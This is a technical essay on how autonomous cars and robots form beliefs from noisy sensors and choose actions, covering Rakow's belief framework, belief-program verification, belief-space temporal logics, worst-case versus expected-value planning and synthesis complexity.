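With many statements, the beliefs can contradict each other. Suppose a car has 100 sensors, and a reliable self-test shows that exactly one is faulty but not which. Each sensor has a 0.99 probability of working. The car therefore believes of each sensor that it works, and also believes that one does not. This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg posed in 1961 using the tickets in a fair lottery.

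A probability threshold for belief above one half prevents the car from believing both a statement and its negation. In *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, Wang (2026) applies the same fact to beliefs about the value of a variable. At most one candidate value can pass the threshold, though that value may still be wrong. With a threshold of 0.6, an agent settles on the first of three values if their probabilities are 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, but on none if they are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21.

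If the threshold were raised to 1, the car would again believe the conjunction of any two things it believes, but no number of readings from a sensor that is right 90% of the time would raise its degree of belief to 1. In the framework of Bacchus and colleagues, even a degree of belief of 1 does not amount to knowledge. After its first reading of 11, their robot gives position 9 a probability of zero, because the likelihood function gives no weight to errors of 2. But if the model rules out only errors greater than 2, the robot does not *know* that it is not at 9.

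A better approach is to keep the probabilities and apply the threshold once, to the whole statement the action depends on. The car then turns only if there is at least a 0.95 probability that the lane is clear *and* the side street is free.

### Belief programs

Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque introduced a programming language for such tests in 2015. Their belief programs extend GOLOG, a robot language built on the situation calculus, and every condition in them refers to what the robot believes. Hofmann and Belle (2022), in *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains*, give a small example. A robot starts 3 metres from a wall and must come within 2 metres of it:

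```
measure the distance
while not certain that the distance is at most 2 m:
    move 1 m towards the wall
    measure the distance
```

The sonar is right 80% of the time and otherwise reads 1 metre too long or too short. A move covers the intended distance 60% of the time and is otherwise 1 metre too long or too short.

In the sample run, the robot reads 3, tries to move but stays where it is, and reads 3 again. Its second move succeeds, and it reads 2. It has now reached its goal, but its readings don't rule out that it is still at 3 metres. The likelihoods in the example give it a degree of belief of about 0.97 that it is close enough, so a program that tested for 0.95 would stop here. This program requires certainty, so the robot moves again and reads 1. Because the sonar never errs by more than 1 metre, the robot must now be within 2 metres, and the loop ends. With a sensor that has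 no such limit, like the colour sensor, a loop that waited for certainty might never end.

Hofmann and Belle mainly worry that people find such runs hard to follow. Their full example, in which the robot also backs away from the wall, takes 17 actions. They define two simpler actions, "go near" and "go far", and translate each into a loop like the one above. A person reading the log at that level sees only two actions, without the noise.

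### Which properties a computer can verify

In *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, Liu and Lakemeyer (2022) study what a computer can prove about a belief program before it runs. In their example, a robot looks for coffee on a line. The coffee is at position 2, and the robot believes it is at 0 or 1 with equal probability. When the robot tries to move one step towards the coffee, it succeeds half the time. Its sensor detects the coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, but gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3. The robot wrongly believes that its sensor is perfect, a kind of error that Rakow's framework also allows.

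One property to check is whether the robot has at least a 0.05 probability of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. If the robot actually starts at 0, it reaches position 1 half the time, and the sensor there gives a false alarm one time in ten, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, just enough. But the designer knows only that the robot starts at 0 or further away. From any other start the probability is zero, and the property must hold for every possible start, so the program does not satisfy it.

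The robot can become certain in two steps only through a false alarm at position 1. That outcome would satisfy a specification that covered only what the robot should come to believe, so a safety specification also needs to cover the facts.

A verification problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and always gives the right answer. Liu and Lakemeyer obtained these results:

| Case | Decidable? |
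|---|---|
| The effects of actions do not depend on the situation, but their likelihoods may | No |
| Likelihoods do not depend on the situation, but effects may, in a limited way | No |
| Neither effects nor likelihoods depend on the situation | Left open |
| Any effects and likelihoods, but the property has a limit on the number of steps | Yes |

Liu and Lakemeyer proved the negative results using probabilistic automata, simple machines that change state at random as they read letters. No algorithm can decide in general whether some sequence of letters brings such a machine to an accepting state with at least a given probability. They showed how to write any such machine as a belief program, so an algorithm that verified all belief programs would solve this problem too. The second case excludes sensors altogether, because a sensor is useful only if its readings depend on the situation,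 so noisy actions alone are enough to make verification undecidable.

"Within two steps" sets a limit, unlike "eventually", so the algorithm has to consider only finitely many sequences of actions. There may still be infinitely many starting points, but it can sort them into finitely many types. The coffee robot has three: a start at 0, at −1 and anywhere further away. Existing tools such as PRISM and Storm can then check each type. The proof also assumes that every action has finitely many possible outcomes and that the property does not nest one probability inside another.

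A step limit suits a single turn at a junction, which takes a few seconds, but not a requirement such as "never collide". For such a requirement, undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program, so an engineer may still find a proof for a particular one. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025), a longer article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, develops the approach and again covers both the logic and decidability.

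### Temporal logics over probability distributions

A designer can also put degrees of belief into the specification and have a computer derive the controller from it. *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2023; presented at a conference in 2016) introduces Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic (GDTL) for this purpose. GDTL has the "always", "eventually" and "until" operators of LTL, but its basic statements are about a normal distribution, given by the robot's estimate of its state and a matrix *P* that describes the uncertainty in that estimate. For example, G(tr(*P*) ≤ 0.9) means that the total variance never exceeds 0.9.

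They tested the method on a wheeled robot in an arena of about 4.1 by 3.5 metres. Four fixed cameras tracked the robot, and its position estimate was better where more cameras could see it. The robot had to keep travelling between two regions, using a different corridor in each direction and avoiding an obstacle in the middle. Its uncertainty had to stay below 0.9 everywhere and at most 0.6 in the corridors. Computing a controller took about 33 seconds. In nine trials, the robot completed 24 cycles and met the specification in all of them. The result is an encouraging demonstration but weak evidence of safety, since 24 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of more than 10% per cycle.

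The formula for avoiding the obstacle also refers to the robot's estimated position, so a robot could satisfy it while it was actually inside the obstacle. The limits on uncertainty make this less likely but do not rule it out. In a follow-up, *Control in belief space with temporal logic specifications using vision-based localization*, Leahy, Cristofalo and colleagues (2019) replaced the fixed cameras with a quadrotor that followed the ground robot, and reported ten successful trials.

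Later work builds on signal temporal logic and lets designers set the acceptable risk directly. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe this logic as an extension of LTL to continuous signals and explicit time limits. In *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026) let a designer require, for example, that a condition hold with a probability of at least 95%. For a normal distribution, the mean must then clear the limit by at least 1.645 standard deviations. The aircraft with a mean altitude of 1,050 feet and a standard deviation of 87 feet can be 95% sure only that it is above about 907 feet. If it may descend only when it is 95% sure of being above 1,000 feet, it must stay at its current altitude, even though its best estimate is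 above that limit.

Han and colleagues proved that their planner finds the best plan in its model whenever a plan exists. In simulations, the robot was not instructed to explore, but it detoured to places where its sensors worked better because it could not otherwise reach the required confidence. The planner assumes that every future measurement will match its prediction, so its plans do not account for readings that shift the robot's estimate of its position.

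## Projecting futures inside a belief and choosing an action

In Rakow's framework, the car, Ego, chooses an action by simulation. It tries out its possible actions in every alternative reality in its current belief, against every move the other car could make there, and compares the results with its ranked goals. It then takes the first action of the best strategy it finds, forms a new belief and repeats the process.

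### Three kinds of strategy

Rakow distinguishes three kinds of strategy, which differ in the history that ego's next action depends on.

| Strategy | Responds to | Runs in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-observing | The true values of chosen statements so far | The design-time world | Shows what ego could achieve if it could see those facts |
| Doxastic | The sequence of beliefs ego has formed | The design-time world | Describes what ego actually does |
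| Possible-worlds | The believed history within a reality | Each reality in ego's current belief | Simulates what ego could do |

For example, a truth-observing strategy based on ego's tile and the other car's type can have ego turn at tile 2 exactly when the other car is fast. Ego cannot follow this strategy because it cannot observe the type, but engineers can use it as a benchmark.

A strategy achieves the goal list only up to the level reached in its worst run, across everything the environment might do. One strategy dominates another if it achieves at least as high a level. Inside a belief, this must hold in every reality the belief includes. A strategy is dominant if no other strategy beats it.

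### One decision, step by step

Take the earlier case in which a slow blue car looks red from a distance, so that ego at tile 1 believes it is fast. Ego can simulate three plans in that reality:

- Turn at once. This is impossible at tile 1, so the plan fails the first goal and achieves only level 0.
- Drive straight past the side street. Ego avoids a collision but misses its turn, which is level 2.
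- Drive forward one tile, then turn. The fast car has left the crossing tile by the time ego enters it, and ego reaches the side street one step later. This is level 3.

The last plan is best, and it begins with a move forward, so ego moves forward.

At tile 2, ego has corrected its belief. Turning would now reach only level 1, while driving on reaches level 2, so ego drives on. If the red car is fast, ego makes the opposite mistake, then corrects it and turns.

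Ego's first belief is false in both cases, but each belief supports moving forward, which is also the right action. Ego can then drop its plan because the framework doesn't commit it to one. Rakow suggests that an engineer could require some commitment, for example that at least some of the best strategies under the previous belief are still best under the new one. Without such a requirement, a car might change its plan with every reading and hesitate in the middle of a junction.

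### Automatic and autonomous systems

Ego still trusts the sensor that swaps red and blue at every distance. An engineer who knows about the fault could correct ego's beliefs, but in an example from Rakow, the engineer instead adds a rule that ego should turn if it believes a blue car is coming and should not turn if it believes a red one is.

| Other car | Ego believes it is | Best action in ego's simulation | Result | Action under the rule | Result |
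|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, blue | Fast, red | Turn | Collision | Drive on | No collision |
| Fast, red | Slow, blue | Drive on | Missed turn | Turn | Safe turn |

The rule is a doxastic strategy, because it depends only on ego's beliefs, and it performs as well as a strategy with access to the other car's type. But the rule makes ego turn when ego's own simulation predicts a collision. Rakow calls such a system automatic, because it carries out decisions that an engineer made in advance and uses its beliefs only as labels for situations. A system decides autonomously if it always takes an action that a dominant strategy prescribes in its current belief.

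Deciding autonomously does not guarantee success, as the collision in the table shows. Rakow therefore calls a system autonomous-decisive only if it also does as well in the design-time world as any strategy that responds directly to the system's observations. The 2023 version has a stricter category, the optimal autonomous-decisive system, which Rakow compares with strategies that use all the facts. A car with poor sensors can pass the 2022 test by making the best of them, but it can pass the 2023 test only if its sensors and built-in knowledge are good enough for the task.

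The automatic system is safer here, but Rakow argues that an autonomous system with a robust model of the world can work out a sensible action in a situation nobody foresaw, whereas a rule-based system may have no rule that applies. Engineers also have to check that the rules cover every case, and a rule for a rare situation gets little testing on the road. They can test an autonomous system's predictions throughout every journey by comparing them with what happens next. This argument depends on the model being robust, and ego's model is not robust while it treats a faulty sensor as reliable. Another drawback of the engineer's rule is that ego's beliefs would not explain why it had turned, since they would include a prediction that turning would cause a crash.

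### When the realities disagree

Ego can take only one action at a time, but its belief may contain several realities. A possible-worlds strategy is *current-state decisive* in a belief if it prescribes the same action at every state ego thinks it may now be in.

Uncertainty doesn't always prevent ego from choosing an action. Suppose ego is at tile 1 and has no information about the other car's colour. Its best strategy is to turn at tile 2 if the other car is fast and drive on if it is slow. Both branches begin with a move forward, so ego can act. But if the sensor still gives no information at tile 2, the strategy prescribes turning in one reality and driving on in the other, and ego cannot follow it.

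The simulation at tile 1 did not reveal this problem because a possible-worlds strategy can respond to anything that is true in a reality, including the type of car, which ego cannot see. Ego therefore plans as if it will soon find out which reality it is in.

Ego's doubt about whether it starts at tile 1 or tile 2 is Rakow's main example of indecision. If the other car looks red, ego believes it can turn safely in both realities, but at different moments. It can be sure that a successful action exists without being sure which one. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) describes a similar distinction in logics of strategy between *de dicto* ability, which ego has, and *de re* ability, which it lacks. A player has a *de dicto* ability if they know that some strategy will achieve their goal, and a *de re* ability if there is a particular strategy that they know will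 achieve it.

The engineer has three remedies:

- **Better sensing.** A sensor that locates the junction would rule out one of the realities.
- **More knowledge.** An engineer who knows that ego always starts at tile 1 can add this as a hard belief. They could instead add a rule to turn after one step if the car first looked blue, and otherwise to drive on. The rule works because the sensor swaps colours at the start, but it makes the system automatic.
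- **Weaker goals.** Rakow's example is an instruction to choose the safe option when uncertain. If ego gives up the turn, it can drive on from either tile without a collision.

How much the engineer has to weaken the goals depends on which part of Rakow's account they follow. If ego reaches tile 2 without knowing the other car's colour, driving on is not dominant by the definition, because turning does better in the reality with the fast car, so ego is indecisive. But the procedure Rakow sketches for computing the best actions merges all the realities into one and finds the highest level that ego can guarantee across them. Driving on achieves that level, which is 2, so ego takes this safe option without any weakening of the goals.

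It does not resolve ego's doubt about its starting position. All three goals are achievable in both of those realities, so the procedure looks for a single action that leads to level 3 in both, but none exists. The engineer has to lower the goals explicitly.

### How cautious is the worst case?

In the two-car example, the other car's type fixes its moves. If a fast car could also stop when it reached tile 2, turning would always risk a collision, so ego would never turn, even if almost no driver ever stopped there. A real driver can brake or accelerate at any time, so a planner that allows for everything a driver might do may wait a very long time.

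*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) shows both this problem and a possible solution in simulation. A car had to make an unprotected left turn, with no signal to stop oncoming drivers, who might or might not yield. One planner waited unnecessarily for an approaching car to pass, and another ended in deadlock. The proposed planner used the car's movements to probe the other driver's intentions before committing to the turn. It had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs, which are too few to rule out a collision rate above 10%.

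Worst-case ranking can also fail to reward a car for making progress. The design-time world contains both fast and slow cars, and no strategy can safely turn in front of a slow one. Under Rakow's definition, a strategy that turns behind every fast car therefore ties with one that never turns, because both achieve only level 2 overall. Even a system that believed every approaching car was slow, and so never turned, would pass the 2023 test.

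In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) compare strategies more finely. One strategy beats another if it succeeds against every environment the other does, and at least one more. By this standard, turning behind fast cars beats never turning. For a ranked list of goals, they look for a strategy that always enforces the goals it can currently guarantee and keeps as many of the others as possible achievable, in case the environment cooperates.

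In their example, a robot must clean an office and would ideally also clean a laboratory behind security gates. If it goes to the laboratory first, the building manager might close the gates and trap it there. It therefore reaches the office by a route that avoids the gates, cleans it, and then cleans the laboratory if the gates are still open. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that such a strategy always exists, but they assume that the robot can see the full state of the world, so ego could use the method only inside the realities it believes possible.

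*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes the choice as one between satisfying the goals as well as possible in the worst environment and improving the chances of satisfying all of them in a friendly one. A car should plan for the worst environment when avoiding collisions, but it can plan for a friendly one when making the turn.

A standard of rationality can also be too weak for safety. Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, rule out a strategy only if another gives a better result whatever the other agents do. In their example, two vehicles meet at a crossing, and each can move or wait. The standard allows a vehicle to move immediately because it gets across if the other waits, even though they crash if both move. This standard may be a reasonable model of other drivers, but an engineer would not want ego to follow it.

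Planning for the worst case also lets a single reality rule out an action, however unlikely that reality is. If ego's belief contains a slow car with a probability of one in a million, ego cannot turn. The engineer can let the belief formation function discard such unlikely realities, but this sets a probability threshold without considering how severe each mistake would be. The planner then treats a discarded reality as impossible, whether it contained a scratched bumper or a fatal crash.

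### A wrong model of the other driver

A simulation can start from the right positions and speeds and still predict the wrong future. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), another car was approaching at about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the driverless car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight on and hit the driverless car's rear right side. Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that the crash injured two people.

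The police considered the other driver most at fault. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, and said its software had to choose between two risks. Continuing could have caused a severe frontal collision if the other car had turned right, but that car went straight on, so stopping left the driverless car in its path.

A rule to take the safe option when uncertain would not have settled whether to stop or continue, because each was dangerous in one of the two futures. Cruise determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash, so the set of actions a planner considers also matters. A worst-case planner might have avoided the dilemma by not starting the turn, but only if its model allowed for a speeding driver going straight on from a right-turn lane. If the model assumed that drivers obey lane markings,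 the planner could have found the turn safe in every reality it considered and still crashed.

### Choosing by expected value

Many planners use degrees of belief instead of ruling out an action whenever one possible outcome is bad. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability of each result and each sensor reading, and a numerical reward for each action in each state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes. Later rewards usually count for less.

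*Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies this model to driving. A prediction program supplies several possible paths for the other road users, with probabilities. The car chooses among nine manoeuvres, following one of three routes either exactly or one metre to the left or right. Each manoeuvre lasts two seconds, and the planner looks eight seconds ahead. The reward balances safety, efficiency and comfort.

To save time, the planner uses an approximation called QMDP, which evaluates each action as if all uncertainty will disappear after it. Rakow's possible-worlds strategies rest on a similar assumption. Neither method counts the information an action would bring, such as whether another driver yields when the car edges forward. Slowing down can still be worthwhile because it keeps several options open. *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties*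 (2024) describes a left-turn planner that models other drivers as aggressive or conservative and as turning or going straight. This planner slows down while their intentions are unclear, then responds to what they do.

Ego's choice at the junction shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a safe turn is worth 1, driving on is worth 0 and a collision is worth −1,000. If *p* is the probability that the other car is slow, the expected value of turning is:

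(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1,000) = 1 − 1,001*p*

Ego should turn if this is above zero, which happens when *p* is below about 0.1%. Suppose its colour sensor is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and both types of car are equally likely at first. After three red readings, *p* is 1 in 730 and ego drives on. A fourth red reading lowers *p* to 1 in 6,562, and ego turns. A worst-case planner that kept both realities would never turn, because no number of readings from this sensor can rule out a slow car.

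But a fleet that made 123,560 turns at exactly that level of confidence would have about 19 collisions on average. If the engineer changes the value of a collision to −1,000,000, ego needs seven red readings before it turns, but no finite penalty reproduces the strict ranking in ego's goal list.

A policy with a high expected payoff can also have a bad worst case. In an example from *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (2016), the best expected payoff is 45, but the policies that achieve it can end with 0. The paper's method looks for the highest expected payoff among policies that guarantee a minimum, which is 5 in the example. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, require the minimum only with a chosen probability, so a designer can first limit the risk of a very bad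 outcome and then seek the best average result.

| Approach | What the designer must supply | What it guarantees if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every situation and every move by others that could matter | The goals up to level *n* in every run |
| Expected value | Probabilities, and a value for every outcome | The best average result, but no limit on how badly a single run can go |
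| Expected value with a fixed minimum | The same, plus a minimum payoff | The best average among policies that never fall below the minimum |
| Expected value with a probable minimum | The same, plus the probability of meeting the minimum | The best average among policies that meet the minimum with at least that probability |

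## Checking at design time whether workable beliefs can be formed

Suppose an engineer has modelled the junction, ranked the goals, chosen the sensors and hard beliefs, and fixed the set of beliefs that ego can represent. Before writing the belief formation function, which turns observations into beliefs, the engineer can check whether any such function would work. If none would, better perception software will not help, and the car needs another sensor, a larger set of beliefs or easier goals.

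Rakow argued in 2022 that this question is decidable. The algorithm takes as input the design-time world, the goal list, the knowledge base, the observations and the possible beliefs. It determines whether some knowledge-consistent belief formation function and some doxastic strategy together make an autonomous-decisive system, and constructs both if they exist. Rakow's 2023 report restates the theorem with a stricter standard of success. Both versions give only proof sketches, and some of the details affect the answer.

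### Choosing beliefs as moves in a game

The main idea is to let a strategy choose beliefs instead of actions. In the 2023 version, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the best actions for each possible belief. To do this, merge the realities in the belief into one structure and use strategy synthesis to find the highest goal level that ego can guarantee there. Then take each action in turn, make it the only one available at the states ego thinks it may be in, and check whether ego can still guarantee that level. If so, it is a best action.
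2. Copy the design-time world and replace each of ego's actions with the beliefs that justify it. A belief justifies an action if the action is one of its best and the belief satisfies the knowledge base at that state. Actions that no belief justifies lead to the undefined state.
3. Find the highest level that a strategy with access to the facts can guarantee in the original design-time world. This is the yardstick.
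4. Synthesise a strategy for the copied world that sees only ego's observations and still reaches the yardstick. Because its moves are beliefs, this strategy is a belief formation function. If there is no such strategy, the answer is no.

Take the car whose sensor swaps red and blue at every distance, and suppose it can represent only four beliefs.

| Belief | Best action |
|---|---|
| Ego is at tile 1, the other car is fast | Move forward |
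| Ego is at tile 1, the other car is slow | Move forward |
| Ego is at tile 2, the other car is fast | Turn |
| Ego is at tile 2, the other car is slow | Move forward |

If the sensor shows red at tile 2, the other car is really blue and slow, so the strategy must choose a belief that justifies moving forward. If the sensor shows blue, the car is fast, so the strategy can choose the belief that justifies turning. The resulting function makes ego believe that the other car is fast whenever the sensor shows blue at the junction. The hard belief that fast cars look red does not prevent this, because the function overrides the sensor reading and the car looks red in the reality that ego now believes in.

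Unlike the engineer's rule for this fault, the synthesised function corrects ego's beliefs, so ego turns because it believes that turning is safe.

Later in the design, the engineer may have a belief formation function to test. Rakow gives a procedure for functions that consist of finitely many rules, each linking a pattern of observations to a belief. The procedure runs the rules alongside the design-time world and checks that ego succeeds whichever of its best actions it takes. A neural network that interprets camera images is not a short list of such rules, so an engineer would first need a simpler model of what the network does.

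### When a belief justifies two actions

A belief can have several best actions, and the 2022 and 2023 algorithms treat this case differently. Suppose ego needs fuel, and its only possible belief is that there is a filling station on the left and another on the right. The design-time world has only one station, and a road sign shows which side it is on.

The 2022 algorithm synthesises a strategy that chooses actions, then attaches a belief that justifies each one. This strategy can use the sign to choose the correct turn, and the single belief justifies both turns, so the algorithm reports success. But a doxastic strategy chooses actions based only on beliefs, and ego has the same belief whatever the sign shows. Such a strategy cannot follow the sign, so the algorithm should report failure.

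The 2023 algorithm gives that answer because it chooses the belief and then requires every action the belief justifies to succeed. This can be too strict. If the station were always on the left, a car that broke every tie by going left would satisfy the theorem, but the algorithm would reject it because the belief also justifies going right. Wrongly rejecting a design loses the engineer a possible option, but this is safer than wrongly accepting one, which may lead the engineer to build a car that cannot do its job.

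### One bound or one for each reality

When ego reaches tile 2 without knowing whether the other car is fast or slow, the definition of dominance leaves it indecisive, while the calculation in step 1 lets it drive on. The definition compares strategies reality by reality, whereas the calculation uses a single bound for all the realities together. These are the goal levels that each plan achieves:

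| Plan at tile 2 | If the other car is fast | If it is slow | Guaranteed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn if it is fast, drive on if it is slow | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Drive straight on | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Under the definition, the plan that depends on the type of car beats driving straight on, but ego cannot follow it without knowing which car it faces. The 2022 definition accepts only actions from dominant strategies that prescribe the same action in both realities, so ego has no best action.

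The 2023 definition of a best action leaves out that condition and includes any action a dominant strategy prescribes at some current state. Taken alone, it would make both driving on and turning best actions, even though turning might cause a crash. Rakow avoids this by separately assuming that ego never forms a belief in which it would be indecisive.

Under the calculation, driving straight on is the only best action, because turning would guarantee only level 1.

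Suppose ego has no colour sensor and cannot represent any more definite belief at tile 2. Then no autonomous-decisive system exists under the definition, and the engineer has to change the design, whereas under the calculation one exists and always drives past the side street. Either version is decidable because there are finitely many realities, actions and goal levels to check.

The single bound is the better choice for safety. Comparing only the two actions that ego can take would not fix the definition. Turning is better against a fast car and driving on is better against a slow one, so neither action dominates the other. To rank avoiding a collision above making the turn, ego has to compare the worst results across realities, as the single bound does. But the engineer should separately check what a better sensor would make possible, because the algorithm can return yes even when ego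 is missing safe turns.

### What counts as success

The answer also depends on the standard used in step 3. In 2022 Rakow based it on ego's own observations, and in 2023 on all the facts.

If the filling station may be on either side and ego cannot detect which, a car that guesses passes the 2022 test but fails the 2023 one. The 2023 test is more useful for choosing sensors, but once they are chosen, the 2022 test is a fairer test of the software.

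Rakow notes that a suitable system is guaranteed to exist if ego can observe everything, can represent the design-time world exactly and has no false hard beliefs. When the check fails, the engineer therefore knows that at least one of these three conditions is not met and can look for the problem there.

A car that never turns can still pass the 2023 test. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible fix. In its example, a robot has five equally valuable rooms to visit. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If the robot has to commit to particular rooms in advance, it should choose Room 1, but if its goal is only to visit as many rooms as possible, it should take the other path, because it will reach two rooms either way.

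With Rakow's strictly ranked goals, committing in advance and scoring each run afterwards give the same result, because a run that reaches level 3 also satisfies every lower level. Cao and colleagues also define a stronger standard, under which the strategy must, after every history, secure the best result still available. If the robot has already visited Room 2 and can still reach Rooms 4 and 5, it must go there instead of settling for Room 3. By that standard, an agent that knows the other car is fast has to make the turn. Their method assumes that the agent sees the full state, as does Rakow's 2023 yardstick, so an engineer could use the method for that yardstick. Step 4 would then have to match the yardstick after each history, not only in the worst run.

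### False beliefs that work

The algorithm tests whether beliefs lead to the right actions, not whether they are true. The car with the swapped colours needs only two beliefs, not four. It can believe that it is at tile 2 facing a slow car whenever it should move forward, and at tile 2 facing a fast car when it should turn. It would then be wrong about its position at the start, and halfway through the turn it would believe that it was back at the junction, about to drive past. None of its hard beliefs rules out these errors, and it would perform as well as a car that knew all the facts.

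Some false beliefs are harmless. Rakow notes that an engineer may accept a car that mistakes a giant flower pot for a litter bin. This is reasonable because the car should avoid hitting either.

Beliefs that are wrong about positions or speeds are harder to defend, even when they lead to the right action. One reason is that the proof of success covers only the design-time world. In an unforeseen situation, a car that believes it is at tile 2 throughout the journey has nothing useful to extrapolate from. Its belief formation function encodes which observations call for which action, and its beliefs serve only as labels for those actions.

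This also weakens the distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. An engineer can convert a rule such as "when the sensor shows blue, turn" into a formally autonomous decision by ensuring that when the sensor shows blue, ego holds a belief in which turning is best. The engineer needs only one suitable belief for each action.

False beliefs also interfere with checks during operation. If ego is at tile 1 but believes it is at tile 2, it expects to reach tile 3 next. It then observes that it is at tile 2. A monitor that compares predictions with observations would raise an alarm even though ego was driving correctly, and engineers would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

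So strange beliefs are acceptable if the function only serves as evidence that a workable function exists, but they are a defect in a function intended for a car. Engineers can rule out such functions by adding ego's true tile and the other car's true type to the knowledge base at every state where these matter. Every knowledge-consistent function then has to get them right. The algorithm may then return no, because ego's sensors may not provide enough information to form true beliefs. Rakow also suggests requiring a function to tolerate a certain rate of misclassified objects, or to cause changes of plan rarely and early enough, but leaves these requirements to future work.

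### Which sensors and beliefs are relevant

If the check succeeds, an engineer may next want to know what the car can do without. Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner asked a related question in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (2011). According to Rakow, they looked for the smallest set of statements about the world needed to synthesise a winning strategy. Rakow extends the idea to systems whose beliefs may differ from the world.

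In the extended version, a combination of the hard beliefs available at each state, the observations and the set of possible beliefs is *weakly relevant* if it allows ego to do as well as a strategy that sees all the facts, and no smaller combination does. There may be several such combinations. For example, one car might have many sensors and simple beliefs, while another has fewer sensors but remembers more of what it has seen. If only one minimal choice of observations exists for given hard beliefs and possible beliefs, those observations are *relevant*, and every workable design must include them.

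Adding a sensor or a possible belief can never change the algorithm's answer from yes to no, because the belief formation function can ignore the addition. An engineer can therefore reach a minimal set of sensors by removing them one at a time and rerunning the algorithm after each removal. This does not identify the cheapest set, because one set counts as smaller than another only if the other contains it, so the method cannot rank one expensive sensor against two cheap ones.

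In an example from Rakow, a system has to calculate its average acceleration. It can observe its position, its speed and the time, but its position readings are wrong when it rains. Speed and time are then the only minimal set of observations, because position and time are not enough in the rain and all three are more than the system needs. If the system knows that it will not rain, position and time become a second minimal set, so it can do without the speed sensor.

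The formal definition does not fully support this exchange. A hard belief that is the same at every state only restricts what ego may believe. If a belief formation function works with such a hard belief, the same function also works without it, so the hard belief can never be part of a minimal combination. Believing that it will not rain also does not correct the position readings if it does rain in the design-time world. To drop the speed sensor, the engineer has to remove rain from that world, and someone then has to make sure the system never operates in the rain.

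Knowledge that varies from state to state can replace a sensor more directly. If a traffic control system adds "the other car is fast" to the knowledge base only when that is true, the message gives ego the same information as a working sensor would.

### How much computation this takes

The algorithm depends on strategy synthesis, and synthesis for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete. The time synthesis needs can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and no algorithm can avoid such growth in every case. If a formula of length n took exactly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a formula of length 5 would take over four billion steps.

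Rakow's procedure also requires many synthesis runs. Step 1 can require five runs for each of ego's 255 initial beliefs, three to test the goal levels and two to try the actions, which makes 1,275 runs in total. Each run is small because ego sees everything inside its own simulation.

Step 4 is harder because the strategy can depend only on ego's observations. The synthesis program has to track every state of the design-time world compatible with those observations. If ten states look the same to ego, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets of them, and the program may need a separate entry for each. Twenty such states give more than a million sets. Computer scientists call these sets belief states, but they are part of the calculation and need not match anything ego believes.

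Two lines of recent work reduce this burden in practice. Both use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, which suits a manoeuvre that ends. The designer has to define the ending carefully, because the controller in this setting determines when a run ends. For ego, "never collide" must be paired with a goal such as passing the junction or reaching the side street. Otherwise a controller could satisfy the formula by ending the run after one safe step.

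*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that, after each step, rewrites the goal as a condition on the steps that remain. When a value is hidden, each possible value may leave a different condition, and the program requires all of these conditions to be met. In one example, a controller sets an output and sees only one of two signals. If the hidden signal is on at the end, the output must have matched the visible signal at some point. If it is off, the output or the visible signal must have been on at some point. A controller that sees both signals can finish in one step, but one that can't see the hidden signal has to meet both conditions, which can take two steps.

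The program treats logically equivalent conditions as a single state, which keeps the worst case doubly exponential. An earlier implementation by Lucas Tabajara and Moshe Vardi could grow triply exponentially. The new program also searches for a winning strategy while it builds the game, so it can often stop before constructing every state.

Alon and colleagues compared the two approaches with a limit of 90 seconds per problem. On 1,617 problems designed to include hidden information, the new program was between 28 and 127 times as fast as the better of the earlier programs, depending on the family of problems. They also took 150 problems from a synthesis competition and hid a random half of the environment's variables, repeating this ten times. On these problems, the new program was between about 5 and almost 7,900 times as fast. These results show how quickly the tools are improving, but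 the competition problems are counters and games such as Nim, so the results do not indicate how long a traffic problem would take.

In *Multi-Property Synthesis*, Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) deal with several goals that may conflict. Their program computes in one pass which subsets of the goals are achievable from each state, instead of testing each subset separately. It gives every goal a yes-or-no variable, so a short formula can stand for many subsets. If goals 1 and 2 are achievable together but goal 3 is not, the formula "not goal 3" covers all four achievable subsets, including the empty one.

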